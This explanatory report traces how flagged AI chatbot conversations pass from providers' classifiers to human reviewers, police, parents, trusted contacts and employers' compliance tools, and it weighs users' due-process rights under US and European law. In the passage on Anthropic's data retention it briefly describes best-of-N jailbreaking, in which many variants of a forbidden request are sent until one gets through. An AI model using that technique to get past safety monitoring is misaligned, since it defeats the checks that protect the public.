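# Who sees flagged AI conversations and what due process users are owed

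## What happens when a conversation is flagged

Providers, the companies that run AI chatbots and store users' conversations, scan those conversations for signs of misuse or danger. This is usually called abuse monitoring. When an automated system finds something, it flags the conversation or the whole account, and the exchange becomes a record about the user. Reviewers at the company may read that record, and police officers, courts and, in some settings, an employer may read it later. The people and systems that a flagged conversation can pass through make up its escalation chain.

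Some flagged conversations involve ordinary rule-breaking, such as fraud. Others are harder to classify, because people bring their worries and feelings to chatbots as well as their work. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, point out that such text is private in an unusual way, because the user addresses it to nobody in particular but a company stores it on servers where software and staff can read it.

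### One message through the chain

In this invented example, a warehouse worker who lost his job the previous afternoon types into a chatbot at one in the morning, "My supervisor is going to pay for this. He won't see it coming." He may be thinking of a lawsuit. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives the fullest public account of what would happen next in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). It describes the steps but not the records they produce, so the scores and notes in this example are a reconstruction of what such steps usually produce.

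A record exists before anyone suspects anything. The provider's servers hold the message, the time and the account that sent it, and the only use so far is to generate a reply. Cheon and colleagues take that use as their baseline and ask, at each later step, what has changed: who receives the text, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it moves. (They are open that the baseline is a normative choice and not a finding about what users expect.)

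Next, automated tools check the conversation. OpenAI's include classifiers (models that sort text into categories such as "threat"), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. The tools analyse behaviour as well as words, so a pattern across many chats can matter even when a single line would not. If a classifier rates the worker's message as a likely threat, the new record is the flag, probably with a category and a risk score attached. No person has read anything yet, but the text is now in a queue that staff can open.

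A person then reads the flagged exchange. At OpenAI, trained reviewers also look at the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time, so they may see the worker's earlier messages about his debts or his marriage. The reviewer can dismiss the flag or set it aside as low risk, find a breach of the rules, or send the case up for closer review. Each choice leaves a record of the decision, probably with a note giving the reason. If the worker then asked how to file a claim for unfair dismissal, the note might read "venting, no action", but there would still be a record that someone had checked him for violence.

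After a breach, OpenAI can disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop him from opening new ones. This requires it to hold details that link a person to an account. The user first finds out at this point that anything has happened, and he can appeal against the ban. As a milder measure, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, Constantin reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026), and OpenAI may pause the account after this happens several times. Since July 2026, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's also get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence.

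Staff investigate a limited number of cases further, assessing the overall risk against what OpenAI calls structured criteria. Cheon and colleagues could not find those criteria in any of the company's public documents. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases, so they presumably see some of the material. The investigation produces a file containing a risk rating, the reasons for it, excerpts from the chats, and whatever the account details show about who the user is and where they live.

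OpenAI notifies the police if it concludes that there is an imminent and credible risk to other people, even if the user hasn't specified a target, means or time. This is a proactive referral, meaning that nobody in government asked for it. According to Cheon and colleagues, the police may receive all or part of the conversation, together with account information, and the choice can matter a good deal. In a Brazilian case that Rijo describes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), OpenAI passed information about a farmer to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer's lawyer argues that investigators received his client's messages but none of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI can also suspend an account without notifying the police, as it did in June 2025 with an account whose owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the following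 February.

Once the police have the text, the provider no longer controls who sees it. Detectives, prosecutors, defence lawyers and a judge may all read it, and its purpose shifts from preventing harm to punishing someone. In a Florida case from September 2026, a woman allegedly wrote to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Anthropic reported the chat, and deputies arrested her at home, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*. According to the arrest report, an automated system flagged the chat and a person then reviewed it, but Anthropic had not confirmed the specific case when Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) appeared. The woman was charged with making written threats. Some threat statutes assume that another person received the threat or could have seen it, and Cheon and colleagues note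 that whether text written only to an AI qualifies is a separate legal question. The same question would arise for the warehouse worker.

### The main kinds of flag

The worker's message would count as a threat to others. Other flags start in the same scanners and travel elsewhere.

When a user writes about suicide, the chatbot mostly responds by offering crisis lines and encouraging the person to talk to someone. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. It may instead alert parents with linked accounts that their child shows signs of acute distress, though the parents cannot read the conversations. Cheon and colleagues distinguish such alerts from referrals because an alert mainly leads to care, while a referral can turn a conversation into evidence. Of the six US companies whose policies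 they read, only OpenAI limited police referral to risks to others. The other five companies' policies leave open the possibility that a self-harm conversation could go to the police. Parental alerts can also fail to arrive. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating across more than a dozen parent-linked accounts, and no alerts arrived.

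Providers have the least discretion over child sexual abuse material. US law requires a provider that knows of apparent material to report it, whether or not harm is imminent, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports on to law enforcement. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for January to June 2026, roughly three hundred times the rate at which the company refers users to the police over violence. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a further detection tool in November.

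Flags for cyber or weapons misuse concern what a user is trying to build or break into, and the account may belong to an organised group. OpenAI bans these accounts and describes some of them in threat reports, so the record can become public. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) covered one such report, which included accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers, and people posing as law firms and US officials. Some weapons restrictions apply before any flag. Constantin reported that ChatGPT will withhold practical weapons information from teenagers even when nothing suggests violent intent.

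### Referral and compelled disclosure

The police can also get the worker's conversation through legal process, meaning a subpoena, court order or warrant that compels a provider to hand over data. In that case, an officer already has some reason to look at this person. In a proactive referral, the provider identifies the suspect. Cheon and colleagues define this as a provider giving a state authority information from a private conversation with an AI without being asked. The law also permits emergency disclosure, in which a provider voluntarily hands over data when someone's life or physical safety is in danger. The police may ask for the data, or the provider may offer it.

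OpenAI publishes counts of the requests it receives from governments. "Non-content" requests seek data other than the conversation itself.

| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Of these, data disclosed | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

Government requests for the content of chats nearly doubled from one half-year to the next. In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in only one of the ten emergencies in which authorities asked for it. In the third quarter of 2026, it made more than 200 referrals to the police on its own initiative. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but OpenAI seems to contact the police more often than governments ask it for the content of chats. Rijo points out that the company did not break down its referrals by country, type or outcome, or give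 a figure for any earlier quarter. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027.

A flag that a reviewer dismissed does not lead to a referral, but the provider may still have to disclose the note about it in response to legal process for as long as it keeps that note.

### What due process is, and who owes it

Due process in its ordinary sense is fair procedure for a person whom a decision affects. Justia's *Procedural Due Process Civil*, a guide to the American case law, puts notice and a hearing before an impartial tribunal at the core. Judge Henry Friendly of the US Court of Appeals drew up a longer list in 1975, with hearings before government agencies in mind. As Ballotpedia gives it, the list includes:

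- notice of the proposed action and of the grounds for it
- a chance to argue against the action, with evidence and witnesses
- the right to know the opposing evidence and to cross-examine adverse witnesses
- an unbiased tribunal, which keeps a record and decides only on the evidence presented
- the opportunity to have a lawyer

For flagged users, the basic elements of due process are being told about the decision, getting reasons for it, having a chance to respond, and being able to have someone impartial review it, since a full hearing over every suspended chatbot account would be absurd.

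The US Constitution guarantees due process only against the government. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take a person's life, liberty or property without it, and the Supreme Court read those words narrowly as early as 1883: "Individual invasion of individual rights is not the subject-matter of the amendment." The due process guarantee that binds the federal government has the same limit. The *Constitution Annotated*, an official commentary from the US Government Publishing Office, explains that the rule keeps federal law out of much of private life and spares the state blame for conduct that was not its own. *State Action Doctrine*, an essay in the University of Richmond's repository, adds that a government can pass a statute if it wants to restrain private organisations.

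There are exceptions that bear on the escalation chain. The Supreme Court has found state action where a guard at a private amusement park was also a deputy sheriff, and where a mayor and a police chief had publicly backed the segregation that a lunch counter then enforced. The *Constitution Annotated* says no clear formula separates such cases from purely private ones. Under these cases, a provider that reports a user voluntarily appears to be a private actor, but one that scans because officials pressured it might not be. The guarantee binds the police either way, so the warehouse worker would have constitutional rights against the officers who arrested him, but usually none against the company that gave them his name.

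A claim that a provider "owes" a flagged user notice or an appeal may rest on a statute, such as the European Union's rule on human intervention in automated decisions. It may rest on a contract, though the terms users accept tend to favour the company, and Cheon and colleagues read Anthropic's terms as leaving reports to its sole discretion. Or it may rest on fairness, which no court will enforce. Cheon and colleagues argue from fairness that the provider should bear the burden of justifying a referral, because it moves the conversation out of its original setting and, unlike the user, knows the detection standards.

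What the worker should be owed depends partly on what should happen to his message, and there are three main views on that. The first is that providers should report dangerous users to the police more often, because a banned user is still free to act. The second is that providers should refer users to the police only in rare cases, for serious and normally imminent threats that a human has reviewed, and under conditions the provider has published in advance. The third is that providers should be unable to read conversations at all, so that they have nothing to flag or hand over.

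## Who reads flagged conversations at AI companies

Whether a company reports more users or very few, someone there has to read the conversation first. Who reads it, if anyone, depends largely on the kind of account. Under the provider's standard terms for free and personal subscriptions, staff and sometimes outside contractors may read a flagged chat. A bank that buys the same model for its employees can often arrange for nobody at the provider to read their chats.

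### What puts a chat in front of a person

An automated flag is usually what sends a conversation to human reviewers. OpenAI uses people at this stage because software can detect a worrying signal without identifying what the user meant. People also write about violence in fiction, in history essays and in anger at the news. Reviewers have to judge whether the user broke the rules and whether the user might hurt someone, and the answers can differ. For example, a person who asks for help with a vicious message to an ex may have broken the rule against harassment without being a physical danger to anybody.

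OpenAI's April 2026 account describes at least two levels of human reader. First-level reviewers assess what the classifiers and other tools flag, then clear it, act against the user's account or pass it to the next level. Investigators take a limited subset of cases with signs of serious real-world harm and rate the overall risk using the "structured criteria", while mental health and behavioural experts advise on the difficult ones. In August 2025, OpenAI described one small team that could ban accounts and whose findings could lead to a police referral. The company may have added a stage since then, or it may only be describing the process more fully.

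Anthropic has a stricter default for consumer accounts. Its employees cannot open a conversation unless the user agreed to share it when giving feedback or the company needs to review it to enforce its usage policy. The second exception could cover any flag for misuse, so the default mainly protects users the software hasn't flagged.

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that people read a subset of chats to improve the product and for safety. To improve the product, reviewers rate Gemini's answers and suggest better ones. Safety review includes dealing with breaches of the terms of service. Users can stop product-improvement review by turning off the "Keep activity" setting or using temporary chats, but neither choice stops safety review. When a user submits feedback, Google collects up to a day of their recent chats along with the comment, even if the setting is off, and a specially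 trained team reviews them.

OpenAI staff can also open unflagged chats. The reasons OpenAI lists are customer support, legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improving its models. Someone who is only rating answers could come across a threat by chance. Microsoft lists preventing abuse among its uses of conversations with the consumer version of Copilot, its chatbot. It describes human review in more detail for Azure, its cloud platform for businesses.

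### Employees and contractors

OpenAI's help page on consumer data says that both authorised staff and outside service providers may open chats to investigate abuse. Its April account calls the reviewers only "trained personnel", which many readers would take to mean employees. OpenAI also sends selected portions of content to outside providers for safety purposes and for data annotation (labelling examples used to train or test models). Google likewise uses trained reviewers from its service providers. Anthropic reserves enforcement reviews for "designated members" of its Trust & Safety team, which suggests employees but does not quite rule out contractors.

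Business customers get firmer wording about who can read their prompts. On Azure, only authorised Microsoft employees may read flagged prompts, and those employees are located in the European Economic Area if the customer's service runs there. On Google Cloud, Google gives the task to "authorized Google employees". By contrast, Google tells people who use Gemini at home that contractors may read their chats.

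Each outside firm adds people and systems that can hold a copy of the text. As a safeguard, Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to service providers. This removes the account name but not what the user typed. If the warehouse worker in the earlier example had mentioned his supervisor's name and the town, a reader could probably work out who he was in a few minutes. Google also needs to be able to trace a dangerous chat to an account in order to suspend the user, so presumably it can either reverse the separation or leave the serious cases to its own employees.

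Anthropic makes a similar separation for chats that users allow it to use for training. It removes the link to the user's ID before anyone reviews them, and only a small number of people involved in training have access. But according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, the company may use flagged conversations to improve its internal safety models and for safety research, as well as to enforce its rules. This means a flagged conversation can be read by people who aren't making any decision about the user.

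### What reviewers see and may decide

Reviewers who see only the flagged line will misjudge many cases, but those who read months of chats learn a great deal about someone who may have done nothing wrong. OpenAI has chosen to look at the wider context. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* quotes the company as saying in autumn 2025 that it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". OpenAI was reporting on organised scams, cyberattacks and influence campaigns, where a pattern across accounts may be the best evidence. When the flag is for one person's angry message, looking for a pattern means reading whatever else that person has confided to the chatbot.

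The companies limit access mainly by controlling who can open the files. OpenAI restricts access to people who need to know, requires them to complete security and privacy training first, and logs every access to user content. Microsoft's controls on Azure are the tightest of those the companies describe. Reviewers must work on specially secured computers and get a team manager's approval at the time they need access. These measures should deter a reviewer from snooping on a celebrity or an ex-partner, but they don't protect users from a reviewer who has permission to read a chat and misunderstands it.

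Reviewers' powers also vary by service. On Azure, reviewers follow written guidelines to confirm or correct the software's classification. Google's cloud staff may ask the customer for clarification, and the customer risks suspension if it doesn't address the behaviour or if the abuse is severe or repeated. A company on Google Cloud may therefore be able to explain itself before it is suspended, while an individual on ChatGPT can do so only by appealing after a ban.

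Police files have shown a little of how this works with identifiable users. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two of Anthropic's referrals. In the Florida case described earlier, the woman sent her first message about the sheriff's office at 5:10 a.m. on a Saturday and wrote about a new gun shortly after 1 a.m. on Sunday. According to accounts of the arrest report, a human team read the messages because they were so severe. The alleged threats were about twenty hours apart, so the reviewers apparently saw more than a single line.

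The other case began in San Francisco on a Friday afternoon in August 2026, when a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic banned him and notified the police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday. The man later told a newspaper that he had been joking. Nearly four days is a long time if the threat was imminent, and outsiders cannot tell whether the chat was waiting in a queue or staff were deciding what to do. Internal review was also awkward here because the people judging the threat worked for the company whose staff he had allegedly threatened to kill. That gave them good reason to take the threat seriously, but it also gave them a stake in the decision.

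### What the companies leave out

Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do, but not who does it, how quickly, at what threshold, or what happens to the conversations that staff decide not to report. He does not argue that Anthropic should have kept quiet in either case.

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft likewise describe their reviewers' training or access rights, but not how many reviewers there are or how many cases each one handles in a shift. OpenAI comes closest to giving a number of reviewers, with the phrase "small team". None of the four companies gives an agreement rate, meaning how often two reviewers who read the same conversation independently reach the same decision. If that rate were low, whether a user was banned or the case was dismissed would depend partly on who was working. Caseload also matters, because a reviewer with thirty seconds per case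 can't do the careful reading in context that OpenAI describes.

The only published figure for review speed is a target. OpenAI tries to review some alerts about suicide risk in under an hour, according to its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), but it has not published how often it succeeds.

### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

The one-hour target applies to a feature that can alert someone outside the company. Since May 2026, an adult with a personal ChatGPT account has been able to name one other adult as a trusted contact, who must accept within a week. If software detects that the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to get in touch with the contact first. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the conversation and decides whether to send the alert.

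Under this feature, users are told that a person may read their chat before anyone reads it. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says the company will not send a conversation for human review unless the user has received this notice. The company's April account of violence flags includes no equivalent warning. The obvious reason is that a warning could lead someone planning an attack to delete evidence or move faster, but many of the people reviewers clear were never planning anything.

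The contact learns little about the conversation. The sample alert contains the user's name, a statement that the user discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern, and a request that the contact get in touch. It includes no quotations or transcript. It also includes a warning that the system may have misread the conversation and that the alert may not match how the user is feeling.

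The contact is told little and has to find out the rest. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises asking directly about suicide and calling local emergency services if the person may be in immediate danger. A self-harm flag could therefore still bring emergency responders, possibly including police, to the user's door, based on the decision of a friend who had not seen the conversation. An unnecessary phone call to the user does little harm, but a frightened contact who cannot reach them may well take further steps, such as calling emergency services.

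Parents learn slightly more, since the alert states whether the concern is serious self-harm or a ban over violence, and what OpenAI has done to the account. For self-harm, it also includes crisis helplines and other resources. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts, but the parent is notified if the teenager does. OpenAI's description of these alerts doesn't mention telling the teenager about the review in advance. Because parents cannot read the chats, a father could learn that his daughter was banned over violent conversations without knowing whether she had threatened a classmate or written a gruesome story that a reviewer misjudged.

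### Business and developer accounts

Trusted contacts are unavailable in ChatGPT's business and education workspaces. Many organisations use the models through an application programming interface (API), which lets developers build a model into their own software. The organisation is then the provider's customer, and the person typing may never have heard of the provider.

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for its API, which can hold prompts, replies and the classifiers' verdicts, usually for up to 30 days. Customers who want their content left out must apply. The main arrangements are:

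| Service | Who at the provider may read flagged text | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | OpenAI's reviewers | OpenAI's approval for Modified Abuse Monitoring or Zero Data Retention |
| Azure OpenAI | Authorised Microsoft employees | Microsoft's approval for modified abuse monitoring |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Nobody | Microsoft has opted the product out of human review |
| Google's models on Google Cloud | Authorised Google employees | A Master Agreement in place of the standard online terms |
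| Claude Fable and Mythos models | A small set of approved Anthropic reviewers | Temporary zero retention, or Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, for eligible customers |

These exemptions favour large customers. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers and partners that its account teams manage or that belong to an eligible programme, and it may set stricter criteria for some advanced models. Google staff could read a suspicious prompt from a firm without a Master Agreement, but not the same prompt sent to the same model by a firm with one. Under either of OpenAI's options, the customer takes over responsibility for making sure its users follow OpenAI's rules.

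People may still review some content from exempt customers. If software detects a possible image of child sexual abuse, OpenAI keeps the image for human review regardless of the contract, because it has a legal duty to report. OpenAI can also withdraw the exemption for particular models if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It must first notify the customer in writing, after which its staff may read whatever the classifiers flag.

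In 2026 the providers became less willing to let their strongest models run without monitoring. From June, Anthropic required even customers with zero data retention to let it store prompts and replies from its Mythos-class models for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies this with the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. A single attempt can look harmless, and a system that discards each request after checking it cannot connect the attempts. Human reviewers may open the stored text only through a controlled process, such as after a flag, and a log they cannot alter records every access.

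When a customer buys a model through another company, people at both that company and the model's developer may read flagged conversations. Under the standard arrangement for Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud, a customer must share its data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, and Google also allows its own employees to assess flagged prompts.

Banks, law firms and hospitals objected to the new storage rule, often because regulations restrict who may see their clients' information. Both companies responded with systems that look for patterns across many requests without showing the text to the provider's staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews one called Private Safety Processing. The content stays in customer-controlled storage, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Software still has to decrypt and scan the text,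 but OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of any alert, while the customer gets the full alert.

OpenAI can use that limited signal to decide whether to act against the customer. Its staff could therefore restrict an account without reading any of the text that prompted the alert. This protects confidentiality but removes the human check that OpenAI considers so important for consumers. The customer can respond by sharing the relevant text, for example in an appeal. An employee who typed the prompt doesn't have that choice, because their employer holds the records and decides whether to share them.

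Anthropic's version keeps human review but moves it to the customer's staff. Customers told the company that human review still helps to confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, but that their own people should do it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a plan to send flags for such things as cyberattacks, biological weapons work and stolen login details directly to the customer, without requiring review by Anthropic's staff. The company planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible organisations can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications, though Anthropic may withdraw that option. Once the new system is in place, a colleague in security or compliance may read an employee's prompt if it sets off an alert, and is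 likely to know who wrote it.

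## What employers can see and do

The business versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all let employers search and copy their employees' conversations without waiting for an alert from the provider, including conversations that no software has flagged.

### Access through the employer's account

Large employers often collect chats through a compliance interface, which lets their own software copy conversations from the provider's system. Google and Microsoft also offer search tools for administrators and lawyers.

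| Product | What the employer can obtain | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Conversations, uploaded files and memories (facts ChatGPT has stored about the user) | The workspace owner |
| Claude Enterprise | Chats, files, projects, and sessions with Claude's coding and office agents | The Primary Owner, who alone can switch the interface on |
| Gemini app for organisations | Prompts and replies | Administrators and legal staff with access to Vault, Google's legal search tool |
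| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Prompts and replies | Staff with the right roles in Purview, Microsoft's compliance software |

Employees may not realize that an employer can sometimes read chats they have locked or deleted. Users can lock a ChatGPT chat with a PIN, but according to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, messages from locked chats in these workspaces still go into the employer's logs. The PIN only controls access within ChatGPT. Deleting a chat may not keep it from the employer either. OpenAI keeps the logs for 30 days and advises customers who want a longer record to download them continuously, so the employer may already have a copy when the employee deletes the chat.

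Administrators have been able to search Gemini conversations by user and date since February 2025 (Google, 2025). They can now also place a legal hold on an employee's data, which preserves it for a lawsuit or investigation. If the employee deletes a chat during a hold, it disappears from the employee's view, but Vault administrators can still see it (Google, 2026).

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the person at the top of the workspace has to authorise access to message content, so an IT administrator can't do it alone. But once that person has connected another tool, whoever runs the tool may be able to read what it collects. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists dozens of these tools. The Compliance API also covers what staff ask Claude's coding agent to do and, in a beta version, emails that Claude drafts in Outlook. According to Anthropic, a Primary Owner can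 export the text of chats even without the API.

Employers have fewer records of some uses. They can't get prompts through this interface when developers reach Claude through Anthropic's developer platform, and Google's new holds don't apply to the "Help me write" button in Gmail and Docs. Microsoft records Copilot use more thoroughly. *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026) notes that Microsoft copies prompts and answers into a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them.

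### Scanning tools and work devices

A company with ten thousand employees won't read all their chats, so it uses software to pick out the ones that matter. Data loss prevention tools look for material that shouldn't leave the company, such as card numbers or patient records. Insider-risk tools look for employees who might steal data or otherwise harm the business, and may combine prompts with other signs, such as unusual file downloads.

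The suppliers on Anthropic's list advertise quite intrusive features. Dash Security offers to extract the intent behind a conversation. Forcepoint loads past activity as soon as a customer connects it, so an employer that starts monitoring in December can read what staff wrote in the summer. eSentire investigates policy violations on the customer's behalf, so people at yet another company may see the chats.

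Microsoft's Communication Compliance, part of Purview, scans prompts and replies for confidential information, threats and harassment. An employer can also set it to collect every AI interaction. Microsoft suggests this for organisations that want a general sense of how their people use AI. It warns mainly that they may run out of storage.

Using a personal account at work doesn't reliably keep AI chats private from an employer. Microsoft's tool can also pick up prompts to outside AI services from browser and network activity. Other monitoring software records the screen or keyboard, so it captures chats with any company's chatbot. An employer can also open a laptop it owns and read what is there.

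### From alert to dismissal

Suppose an insurance claims handler types into her company's Copilot, "If he moves my shifts again I'll kill him." In her next message, she asks for help writing a polite email to her manager. Microsoft's *Investigate and remediate Communication Compliance alerts* describes what could happen next.

The software scans about once an hour. If it classifies the first message as a threat, it copies that message into a queue for a reviewer, usually someone in security or compliance. The polite request probably matches no rule, so it doesn't enter the queue. The reviewer sees the full text of the flagged message and can look up Copilot's reply and the claims handler's earlier matches. If the company shares data between its monitoring tools, the reviewer also sees a risk level based on the handler's other activity at work.

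The reviewer can then close the case as a mistake, label the message noncompliant, pass it to a colleague, or open a legal case file containing up to 100 messages. They can also start a ready-made workflow called "Notify manager", and the claims handler's manager is the man she was complaining about. Or they can email her a warning, which is the only one of these steps that would tell her anyone had read her message.

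If the reviewer suspects misconduct, the file will usually go to human resources. Microsoft's *Understand the Communication Compliance workflow* mentions only "legal teams or other departments", because each employer decides who handles discipline. Human resources may interview the employee, and she could first hear of the matter at that meeting. By then her manager, a security analyst and a lawyer may all have formed a view of her. In a UK company, a person would still have to decide whether to dismiss her. DAC Beachcroft, a British law firm, warns that an employer risks losing an unfair dismissal claim if it lets generative AI influence its assessment of guilt, and that it would probably have to disclose its own prompts to the tribunal.

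Microsoft masks usernames by default, limits access by role and logs what investigators do, but the masking is weaker than it sounds. In May 2026 Microsoft began letting analysts in its insider-risk product read prompts and replies while the names stayed hidden, and authorised analysts can reveal the names. Microsoft (2026) switched this on by default and told customers that there was "No impact to users". heise online's *Microsoft Purview* compared unmasking people while preserving their privacy to a square circle. Names also reappear when an employer exports insider-risk alerts to the legal search tools, according to Microsoft. Even when the name is hidden, a colleague can recognise someone from details in a prompt, such as a recent change of shifts.

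An employee may face restrictions without learning why. Risky prompts can raise a person's risk level, and Microsoft lets employers attach automatic restrictions to that level, such as tighter limits on access. The claims handler might lose access to certain files and assume it is a technical fault.

Microsoft's *Create insider risk management notice templates* recommends warning notices as part of staff training and because they help create "a documented audit trail" on people who trigger repeated alerts. A notice therefore tells the employee about the monitoring and adds to the file that the employer could later use to dismiss her.

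### How many employers do this

Nobody has a good count of employers that monitor AI use. *Only 22% of Workers Say Employers Monitor Their AI Usage* (O'Bannon, 2025) reports on a summer 2025 survey of US workers by the consulting firm EisnerAmper. The respondents were full-time desk workers with at least a bachelor's degree who had used AI for work in the past year. Of these, 22% knew of active monitoring by their employer, and 36% said that their company had a formal AI policy. A year later, a survey by SurveyMonkey (2026) and CNBC found that most companies still had no official policy.

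These surveys measure only what workers know. Someone whose employer silently scans prompts would probably say they aren't monitored, so the real share of monitored workers could be well above 22%. The sample also leaves out warehouse staff and anyone without a degree. The lack of policies matters too, because an employee can't follow a rule the employer hasn't written, and at least one court has reinstated a worker partly for that reason.

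### The rules in the United States

US federal law gives employers broad freedom to monitor staff communications. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 bans intercepting other people's electronic communications and opening stored ones without authority. But interception is generally lawful if one party consents, and a monitoring clause that staff accept when they join often counts as consent. The ban on opening stored messages doesn't apply to access that the service provider authorises. An employer that searches its own workspace with tools the provider supplied is therefore fairly unlikely to violate the Act.

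Employers take a greater legal risk when they read an employee's personal account than when they read a work account. In 2008 a federal court in New York ruled against a fitness company that had read a former employee's private email after he left his login details saved on a work computer. A manager who opened someone's personal ChatGPT history through a browser that was still logged in would run a similar risk.

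Connecticut, Delaware and New York require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. New York's law, in force since 2022, requires a written notice at hiring, which the employee must acknowledge, and a notice posted in the workplace. The notice is general, so an employer that gave it at hiring owes the employee nothing more under that law when software later flags a prompt. California goes further in one respect by letting employees of larger businesses request the personal information the company holds about them.

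### The rules in Europe

European employers need a legal basis for collecting monitoring data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Consent rarely counts, because few people can freely refuse their boss. Most employers instead claim a legitimate interest, which they must weigh against the interests of staff. They must also tell staff about the monitoring and collect no more data than they need. They usually have to assess the risks in writing before monitoring people systematically. Employees can request a copy of their data, which may include alerts and reviewers' notes, though employers can withhold some of it to protect other people.

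A Dutch court applied these rules strictly in July 2026. An employer in The Hague had secretly analysed when an employee logged in and out, concluded that the employee was working too few hours, and dismissed them on the spot. Law & More's *Login monitoring and summary dismissal* explains that the court set the dismissal aside because the employer had no adequate legal basis and could have used less intrusive means. The court also said that being off the company network doesn't prove that someone isn't working. Similarly, a record of what someone asked a chatbot doesn't show what they then did.

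Works councils, which employees elect to represent them at a company, can intervene before monitoring starts. In Germany, employers need the council's agreement to use technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A Hamburg labour court considered ChatGPT under this rule in January 2024 and refused to stop a company's staff from using it, because they used private accounts that the employer couldn't access and so couldn't monitor. On that reasoning, a council would have a much stronger case over a company workspace with a compliance interface.

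The leading human rights ruling is Bărbulescu v. Romania. A sales engineer had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. In July 2007 the employer recorded his messages for about a week, found private ones to his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him for personal use of company equipment. Ten years later the European Court of Human Rights held, by eleven votes to six, that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life. They should have examined:

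- whether the employer had told him in advance that it might monitor him, and how
- how much it monitored, and whether it read the content or only tracked the traffic
- what reasons it had, with stronger ones needed for reading content
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what the monitoring led to for him
- what safeguards he had

The engineer knew that the company banned personal use, but his knowledge did not decide the case. So a rule that staff may use Copilot only for work would not by itself entitle a European employer to read the chats that break it.

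The EU's AI Act treats AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk, and an employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using one. Software that gives each employee a risk level based on their prompts seems clearly covered, while a filter that only blocks card numbers probably isn't. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them to December 2027. The Act's ban on inferring emotions at work from biometric data, such as faces and voices, took effect in February 2025. It probably doesn't cover Microsoft's scoring of messages as positive or negative, which is based on their wording.

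Britain has not yet decided how to handle workplace monitoring. A government consultation on it closed on 30 September 2026. Illingworth lists the options as a statutory code of practice, a duty to consult unions before introducing monitoring, and guidance without legal force.

### Dismissals that reached a court

When that consultation closed, Illingworth knew of no employer that had been shown to discipline someone for what they typed into a workplace AI tool. A similar case arose in the Netherlands two months later. A consultant on sick leave had used ChatGPT to discuss how to negotiate a severance package, and his employer found the chats on his work laptop and dismissed him immediately. According to IBTimes UK's *Boss Checks Sick Worker's Laptop, Finds $55,000 ChatGPT Severance Chats* (2026), the court held that he was to blame for how he had used the laptop during sick leave, but that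 this didn't justify immediate dismissal. It awarded him £6,517.42, a small fraction of the package he had discussed in the chats. The employer found the chats by checking the laptop, and nobody has yet publicly tied a dismissal to one of the compliance interfaces.

A Beijing case concerned an employee's use of AI rather than anything embarrassing in the chat. In July 2024 an insurer's legal employee uploaded a spreadsheet of problems from internal audits to an outside AI service, which a manager had recommended to her. The insurer dismissed her a month later for breaching confidentiality. It argued that the service kept users' data to improve its models, which created a serious risk of a leak. The court reinstated her with back pay, according to *员工使用AI辅助办公遭辞退，法院判了！* (2026), a report by China's state radio channel 中国之声. No company rule banned outside AI tools, she had meant no harm, and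 the insurer couldn't show that anything had leaked.

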